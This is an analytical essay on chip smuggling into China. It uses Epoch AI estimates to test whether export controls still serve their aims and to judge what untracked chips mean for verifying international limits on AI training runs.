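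The shortage may not last. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, though it expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to grow. At an assumed price of $20,000, Huawei's best chip already gives about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much processing speed per dollar. Chinese chips are therefore likely to become good substitutes for running models sooner than for training them.

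Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed a compromise that would let American companies sell China chips slightly better than the best it can make in quantity, and would raise the limit as Chinese chips improve, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. That would keep some pressure on Huawei without giving China the best chips. But as long as Huawei can't meet demand, each chip sold under the rule would add to China's compute, so the government would also need to cap the number of chips sold.

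## How the verdict changes with the volume smuggled

Hardly anyone still claims that no chips get through. In December 2026 Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips in them, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. People still disagree about whether the volume is large enough to defeat the controls. Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. The verdict depends as much on what one compares these numbers with as on which of them is right. The shares, ratios and delays are calculated from these estimates rather than measured, so they carry all of the estimates' uncertainty.

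### A third of China's compute, or 3% of the world's

By Epoch's count, the publicly alleged diversions (282,000 H100e) equal about a quarter of the compute China had bought lawfully or made domestically by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.15 million H100e from those two sources, to which the smuggled chips must be added to get China's total.

| Arithmetic | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
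|---|---|---|---|
| China's total, in H100e | 1.44 million | 1.81 million | 2.75 million |
| Smuggled share of China's total | 20% | 36% | 58% |
| The same share if China's total includes rented chips | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| Smuggled share of the world's compute | 1% | 3% | 7% |

The row with rented chips uses ChinaTalk's supply-side count of about 2.7 million H100e, with ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate replaced by each of Epoch's. The last row follows from Epoch's statement that its median smuggling estimate is roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. That total includes the smuggled chips because Nvidia originally sold them, so smuggling changes who has the compute but not how much exists.

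Smuggled chips' share of China's compute shows how much Chinese companies would lose if smuggling stopped. At the median estimate, that is more than a third of the compute they own, a severe loss. Smuggled chips' share of the world's compute is a better guide to whether smuggling could bring China level with the United States, and even the high estimate looks small by that measure. Neither percentage measures how many chips the controls kept out.

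The share also depends on how the chips are used. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of the inference capacity. Their ranges were very wide, at 1–40% and 1–30%. Part of the difference probably comes from the H20s China acquired legally, which are better suited to inference than training.

The Blackwells smuggled in 2025, by contrast, would raise the smuggled share of China's inference capacity. Epoch's index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once, based on its memory and networking as well as its speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, Blackwells supplied about 73% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak processing speed, so they provided about 2.7 times as much inference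 per H100e as other chips did. Applying that ratio to the roughly 140,000 Blackwells smuggled in 2025 would raise the median smuggled share from 36% to about 52%. But if each of the 1.5 million H20s that China imported also counts as a full H100 for inference, the share falls back to about 34%. The two corrections roughly cancel out, but both are crude. In a test with Kimi K3, one Blackwell chip, the GB300, achieved only about half the throughput that Epoch's index predicted.

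A given number of smuggled chips also matters less each year, because the world's supply is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e, more than the high estimate for two years of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times its median for 2024, so smuggling kept pace with supply for a while. But if smugglers moved no more in 2026 than in 2025, their share of the year's new compute would fall by more than half.

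### What China might have bought

The counterfactual test requires an estimate of how many foreign chips China would have bought without the controls. The closest figure is the 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips that companies asked to ship there in six months, as Outlook India reported. If each chip counts as one H100e, the three smuggling estimates equal 9%, 19% and 47% of that number, even though the high estimate covers two years rather than six months.

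The licence applications are weak evidence about demand. Companies had a reason to inflate their requests, several suppliers may have applied to serve the same customer, and some applications may have been speculative. Because Beijing was discouraging purchases, some orders might not have led to sales even with a licence.

The periods also differ, but that probably makes 3.4 million too low. If Chinese demand had grown 2.5-fold a year, as worldwide sales did, 3.4 million in the six months to May 2026 would imply about 4.9 million over the two years before that. The applications also left out Blackwells, which many buyers would presumably have preferred.

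It makes sense, then, to try the test with demand of 3.4 million and with a half and a quarter of that. The test also needs a figure for home production. ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100e of lawful foreign purchases, which leaves roughly 690,000 of the 1.15 million as Chinese-made. Assuming that the controls neither raised nor lowered home production on balance,

share that still arrives = (1.15 million + smuggled) / (demand + 0.69 million)

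| Demand for foreign chips without controls (H100e) | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| 1.7 million | 60% | 76% | 115% |
| 850,000 | 94% | 118% | 179% |

If demand was 3.4 million, the same arithmetic implies that the controls kept out a third of China's potential compute at the high estimate of smuggling and more than half at the median estimate. Halving the demand figure changes the median result more than raising the smuggled volume to the high estimate does, so a better estimate of demand would help settle the argument more than another count of smuggled chips would.

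The results above 100% mostly show that the assumed demand is too low, not that the controls are futile. A company that paid a smuggler's price would normally have bought at least as much at list price. Demand must therefore have been at least as large as lawful imports and smuggled chips together, which is 1.12 million H100e at the median and 2.06 million at the high estimate. This would not hold if Beijing had blocked open purchases while tolerating the grey market.

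A critic who thinks smugglers moved 1.6 million H100e therefore can't easily claim that Chinese demand was modest. Smuggling could have brought the share to 100% only if smugglers had supplied everyone willing to buy at list price. Buyers in the known deals paid premiums of at least 28%, which suggests that smugglers didn't meet all of that demand.

Other evidence on demand is mixed. The market research firm IDC put the Chinese market at about 4 million AI cards in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. So Chinese buyers can evidently buy millions of chips a year, although many of those cards were probably far weaker than an H200. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

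A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's existing AI services need. It put the minimum at about 558,000 H100e, including 128,000 for training. Lawful and domestically made chips would have covered that minimum without any smuggling. But the minimum leaves out chips in reserve, in transit or waiting between training runs. ChinaTalk allowed for these by assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which raises the total to 2.8 million. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million and at 30% about 1.9 million, so the close match between 2.8 million and ChinaTalk's separate count of chips is weaker evidence than it appears. The method also counts only the services Chinese companies were running with the chips they had, so it misses any they didn't launch because they couldn't get enough chips.

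### The ratio of American to Chinese compute

The comparison with the United States is firmer, because public companies own most of the chips on the American side. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, slightly below the 22 million implied by Epoch's smuggling report. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the total, or about 14.2 million. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. That is just over 1 million, close to the 1.15 million used above.

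| American H100e for each Chinese one (arithmetic) | No smuggling | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own | 12.3 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Owned chips plus 0.9 million rented abroad | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

The 0.9 million is a third of ChinaTalk's April total. Renting alone reduces the American advantage from 12.3 to 6.9, slightly more than smuggling does at the median estimate. Smugglers would have needed to deliver about 13 million H100e to make the two sides equal, eight times Epoch's high estimate. Epoch also thought smuggling was unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

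These ratios understate America's total because they leave out every other American owner. Epoch estimates that xAI alone had about as much compute at the end of 2025 as the median estimate for everything smuggled into China. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner rather than by user. The five companies rent many of their chips to customers, and Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show people.

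Epoch AI separately estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Adding the median volume of smuggled chips to the ownership data would give China 9%, close to the customs figure. Chinese customs officials may have recorded some smuggled servers as ordinary imports, in which case the 10% already includes some smuggled chips.

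The American share of the world's new compute has been growing despite smuggling. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's figures, puts it at 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled in 2025, the year the share jumped. American companies' huge spending on data centres probably explains more of the increase than the controls do, but smuggling was clearly too small to offset it.

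China's share of the world's AI compute may fall further even if every smuggling and rental channel stays open. The Institute for Progress expects the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. That is 1.9-fold growth, whereas the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Smuggled memory would also do little to help Huawei fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

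### Each aim at the three volumes

Export controls fail to keep chips from the military at every volume of smuggling. Even if officials stopped 99% of the chips in the low estimate, 2,900 would still get through, enough for several projects that use a few hundred each. This goal depends on who receives the chips, which a national total doesn't show.

Whether the controls achieve their aim of raising the price of chips in China depends on the premium buyers pay over the list price. Epoch's interval for the number of chips smuggled (not their H100e value) runs from 211,000 to 1.09 million, with a median of 466,000. At a list price of $40,000 and a premium of 50%, buyers would have paid about $4 billion extra at the low end, $9 billion at the median and $22 billion at the high end. If the premium stays the same, more smuggling increases the total extra amount that China's AI companies pay. The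 controls fail to raise the price only if smugglers become so numerous or so safe that the premium disappears.

Estimating the delay takes more steps. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would put its models about 13 months ahead if Chinese labs didn't use distillation. Under the formula that converts a compute deficit into a delay, those numbers imply that training methods become about 13 times as efficient each year. If demand was 3.4 million and labs were short of compute in the same proportion as the country as a whole, the controls would have delayed Chinese models by about six months without any smuggling. Smuggling shortens that delay by one month at the low estimate, two at the median and four at the high one. If demand was 1.7 million, the delay without smuggling would be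 only about three and a half months, and smuggling at the high estimate would eliminate it.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress also estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months. Smuggling recovers less than that, even at the high estimate. If the distillation estimate is right, American companies could lengthen the delay more by protecting their models' answers than customs officers could by catching every smuggler.

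Matching the largest AI data centre takes more chips each year. In June 2025 the largest had about 300,000 H100e, and one company owning every smuggled chip in the low estimate would almost have matched it. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e, which Epoch puts at 7% of Colossus 2, so Colossus 2 must have nearly 1.2 million. All the smuggled chips together would fall short of that at the low and median estimates, and at the high estimate a single owner would need 72% of them to match it.

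Matching Huawei's own site is much easier. It would take 28% of the smuggled volume under the low estimate, 12% under the median or 5% under the high one, so a single very large buyer might manage it.

For inference, the number of chips matters less than how operators run them. At DeepSeek's rate per chip, the low, middle and high volumes of smuggled chips could have processed 25%, 57% and 138% of the tokens that China used each day in June 2026. If every user received fast replies from ordinary H100s, the shares would be 0.4%, 0.8% and 2%. The high volume is five and a half times the low one, but a chip's output differs by a factor of nearly 70 between these two cases.

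| Aim | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | Where the verdict flips (arithmetic) | What matters more than volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to the military | Fails | Fails | Fails | Below a few hundred chips | Who receives the chips |
| Raise the price | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the premium lasts | At no particular volume | The premium over list price |
| Delay frontier models | About 5 months of delay left | About 4 months left | About 2 months left, or none if demand was 1.7 million | 2.9 million H100e if demand was 3.4 million; 1.2 million if it was half that | Distillation and the true level of demand |
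| Cap cluster size | Succeeds against the largest clusters | Succeeds against the largest clusters | Could fail | Nearly 1.2 million H100e in one place | How many chips one owner can bring together |
| Limit inference | Mostly succeeds | Uncertain | Fails if operators match DeepSeek's rate | About 1.2 million H100e at DeepSeek's rate | Tokens processed per chip |

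## What leakage means for governing AI risk through compute

Some people support chip controls because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe no matter who builds it, and that restricting compute is the best way to restrain it. As Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can withhold chips, and regulators can count operations. Algorithms and finished models are much harder to detect, withhold or measure.

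Governments could use compute to reduce AI risk in two ways. One government could keep its own developers ahead of a rival's, so that they have time to be careful. Or several governments could enforce a ban on training runs above a certain size. Smuggling undermines the second approach much more than the first.

Smuggling too small to affect a lead in compute can still undermine a limit on compute, because a lead depends on the ratio of chips each side owns and a limit depends on the absolute number that nobody can find. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling reduced American companies' advantage in the chips they own from about 12 to 1 to about 8 to 1. If officials had stopped 98% of the smuggling, the advantage would have stayed close to 12 to 1, but about 13,000 H100 equivalents would still have been in unknown hands, enough for a large training run.

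### How many chips a hidden run would need

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 H100s would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the model was trained on about 25,000 chips. If these were A100s, as the date suggests, they were equivalent to about 7,900 H100s, so the two figures are reasonably consistent. Ten thousand H100s are only 1.5% of Epoch's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025.

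A current frontier run takes far more compute. Ansari cites research finding that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Extending that trend from GPT-4's release to the autumn of 2026 gives about 2.6 × 10^27 operations, or 820,000 H100s running for 90 days. If this extrapolation is roughly right, even a single owner of every smuggled chip in Epoch's median estimate would need almost four months to complete such a run.

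But a secret project might not need to match the largest runs. DePue roughly estimated that Kimi K3, which was only months behind the American frontier, took about 11,000 H100s, not counting experiments. A hidden project would also find it harder to learn from American models' answers. Still, 10,000 hidden chips could now produce a model much better than GPT-4.

Training methods also improve, so matching today's frontier models takes fewer chips each year. The table starts from 820,000 H100s and shows how many would be needed in later years, using three rates from the published range of efficiency estimates.

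| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 270,000 | 91,000 | 30,000 |
| 6-fold | 140,000 | 23,000 | 3,800 |
| 60-fold | 14,000 | 230 | 4 |

The bottom row mostly suggests that such a fast rate can't last. But even at the slowest rate, a run that is impossible to hide today would need only a fairly ordinary data centre three years from now.

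How much leakage matters depends on where governments set the limit on the size of AI training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a specific size, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

| Training banned above | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of Epoch's median smuggled total | Power draw at 1 kilowatt per chip |
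|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 320 | 0.05% | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 3,200 | 0.5% | 3 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations (two proposals) | 320,000 | 49% | 320 megawatts |

Regulators therefore face a trade-off in setting the limit. A low one prevents dangerous models for longer as methods improve, but someone with a few hundred hidden chips could break it. Raising the limit makes it very hard to break in secret, but within a few years developers might be able to build dangerous models without exceeding it.

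The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Their agreement would also require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. They think people could use undeclared chips to exceed the agreement's lowest threshold, 10^22 operations, but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the banned 10^24. That is true of someone with 16 H100s, who would need 18 days to reach 10^22 and about five years to reach 10^24. A buyer with 320 smuggled H100s could break the ban in three months. So the agreement works only if inspectors have already found nearly all the larger clusters.

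### Why smuggled chips are hard to bring under control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He considers a system that would ban training above a limit, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and send new chips only to those centres. He thinks governments could lose this option gradually and without noticing, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

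Investigators can normally trace a chip through invoices, payments and shipping documents. Barnett worries that a smuggled chip may have no honest paperwork after its last lawful owner, so investigators could not find it through financial intelligence or supply-chain records. He thinks widespread dispersal of chips may be irreversible. He also warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

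He expects new production to be much easier to track than chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from a few factories to its data centre. That would stop the hidden stock from growing, but they would still have to find the chips already hidden. By Epoch's estimates, nearly three-quarters of the compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025 arrived in 2025, so waiting two or three years to start tracking chips could leave a much larger stock to find. Tracking would also have to cover Huawei's chips, which would require Beijing's cooperation.

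Barnett thinks training is much easier to restrain than inference. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single small cluster can run it afterward. The parameters of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Containing a dangerous model would therefore mean watching almost every server that could run it. If the chips in Epoch's median estimate were all H100s in servers of eight, they would fill more than 80,000 servers in China. Even stopping all smuggling wouldn't solve this problem, because many lawful owners also have clusters that could run such a model. Barnett concludes that governments would have to act before anyone trained a dangerous model.

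A government that wants a limit should also rank China's sources of compute differently from one that wants a lead. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia probably reduce the American lead more than smuggled chips do, because the rented chips are more numerous. But a limit would probably be easier to enforce on rented chips, which tend to be in large, known data centres whose owners keep records. Barnett recommends that governments encourage small buyers to rent chips rather than own them. If the November 2026 rule on remote access pushes Chinese companies towards smugglers, it could lengthen the American lead but make a future limit harder to enforce.

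### Finding the chips that already exist

Researchers who study how countries could verify an agreement on AI mostly want to begin with the chips that owners declare. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that governments declare their chips and that inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start at once with existing technology.

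Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because distributed training could let many small sites work as one. They acknowledge that their method depends on preventing smuggling.

A census of AI chips could show how many are missing. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest compiling one from chipmakers' sales records, then keeping a registry and inspecting owners at random. The comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's catalogue was a small version of this, but it couldn't show where the missing chips had gone.

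Aarne and Petrie doubt that a census of compute could be complete or prove that no government has a secret data centre, because governments can press companies to falsify records. They still expect a census to reduce unaccounted compute to a marginal amount, comparable to what people could assemble from gaming cards. They wrote this in April 2025, before the largest alleged smuggling cases became public, and their expectation now looks optimistic for China.

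*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes combining several kinds of evidence to find undeclared clusters. Inspectors could ask suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment who their customers are, study infrared images, and follow up on news reports and social media posts about unexplained construction. They could also check a building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Intelligence agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

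Physical searches work well only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold at about 10,000 H100e, which draw 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In a test they cite, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Four sites is a tiny sample, though, and intelligence agencies may do better.

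Those results apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Electricity records are of limited help, because factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power all day. According to Ansari, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation, and no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

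Epoch's data on chip ownership give a rough idea of how many AI chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use the data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to known companies. They expect further work to trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is right, they could make up most of that million.

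Security features on chips would come too late for the chips already smuggled into China, unless someone found those chips and added the features. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for verifying a treaty, such as meters that count a chip's operations, is also the least developed. He cites an estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

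### Objections to worrying about hidden chips

Most of the world's compute is in large clusters that analysts already know about, but smuggling could still leave more chips untracked than one proposed plan allows for. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan for the US and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, from 2030 to 2040. The plan aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, twice the share of chips that the target would leave untracked.

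Such a target becomes easier to meet as the world makes more chips. After one more year of growth at the recent rate, the same 660,000 H100e would be just over 1% of the total. The plan could then meet its target even if nobody had found any smuggled chips, and the hidden chips could still train as large a model as before. Although a percentage makes sense for measuring a lead, a limit needs to set a maximum number of missing chips.

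Chinese officials may be able to find chips that American officials can't. Dealers in China sell smuggled chips fairly openly, and any site large enough to break a high limit needs a grid connection. If Beijing joined an agreement and wanted it to work, it could probably find most of the smuggled stock, perhaps by promising to let owners keep any chips they declared. This is a serious objection to treating smuggled chips as lost for good. Barnett answers that an honest government would also have to convince its rival that it had declared everything. Smuggling makes that harder, because Beijing couldn't produce complete records even if it wanted to.

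The controls may also make an agreement less likely. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". Washington would find it hard to accept a deal that let Chinese companies catch up. If he is right, the controls give China a reason to refuse limits because they protect the American lead.

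Others think the controls could help bring countries into an agreement. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Countries would accept inspections in return for access to chips. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

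Smuggling makes that reward less valuable, because a government whose companies can buy chips on the black market has less reason to admit inspectors. The reward still has value as long as smugglers charge a premium and can't meet demand. The greater problem for Belfield's proposal is probably that China is building its own chip industry and has already discouraged its companies from buying American chips that were available to them. The offer would be more attractive to countries without their own chipmakers.

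### What a few months' lead is worth

How much a lead matters depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Suppose the controls keep Chinese developers four months further behind. If AI improves at a steady pace and never automates its own development, four months may make little difference to either country's security. But if AI systems began doing most AI research and made progress five times as fast, the leader would advance as far in those four months as it now does in 20.

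Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds in their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds differ in whether AI advances to superintelligence or levels off, whether followers can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

Sullivan and Feldman think the case for strict controls is strongest if superintelligence is possible, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. Even a narrow lead could then be decisive, so they think Washington should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. If rivals can catch up through distillation or stolen models, chip controls are less useful but still buy time. If AI levels off and followers catch up easily, the controls offer less benefit and in extreme cases might hurt the United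 States. It would then do better to get its own systems adopted abroad.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) accepts that the policy depends on this forecast but makes the opposite forecast. It says that progress from larger models seems to have stalled and that the leading models are becoming hard to tell apart. It concludes that controls on the best chips mainly cost American companies sales and help their Chinese competitors. As evidence that the controls don't work, it cites GLM-5, a Chinese model that it says relied entirely on domestic chips.

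Later evidence mostly counts against that forecast. In April, CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is too large for progress to have plateaued. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5, reportedly had to delay later models because it lost access to advanced chips. None of this shows that superintelligence is near, though. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that it could arrive in three to five years if larger models keep improving at a predictable rate, as many leaders of AI companies believe they will. Those leaders are also raising money based on that belief.

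Someone who puts the chance of such rapid progress at only one in five could still reasonably support the controls, because the lead would matter so much if that progress occurred. The Brookings argument holds only if that chance is very small or the controls do a great deal of harm.

### Whether anyone would use the lead to be careful

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. If American developers release each model as soon as it is ready, a longer lead gives them no more time to test it. Both countries would still be building systems they might not be able to control, though the United States would build them first.

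The United States could instead use its lead to pause AI development. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if strong export controls preserved its lead and strong security kept anyone from stealing its models. It could then regulate its own developers without worrying that dangerous AI would appear elsewhere. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could slow its frontier development to let safety work keep up, if breakthroughs were hard to copy and China wasn't racing.

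Smuggling shortens the pause that the controls make possible. If Chinese demand was as high as the licence applications suggest, a pause of about two to five months is still possible, depending on the volume smuggled. Developers could use that time to test a finished model more thoroughly or fix a known fault. American companies would have to pause together, because chip controls give them no lead over one another and a company that paused alone could lose its customers to an American competitor.

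Even without a pause, a lead can help a country defend itself. If American companies have the first model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, they can repair their systems before an attacker has a model as good. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument against the objection that efficiency gains make any control on compute useless. They think governments need only control the frontier as it moves, because efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, and that leader can use more capable systems to defend against weaker ones. This is plausible for cyber attacks, but less convincing for a weapon that is much easier to use than to stop. It also assumes that the leader's own systems do what their developers want.

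The AI Futures Project wants a ten-year delay, far longer than any lead the controls have produced. If American developers slowed down for that long on their own, Chinese developers would pass them in the first year, with or without smuggled chips. Such a delay requires a limit that both governments accept, and each would need to be confident that the other wasn't hiding enough chips to break it.
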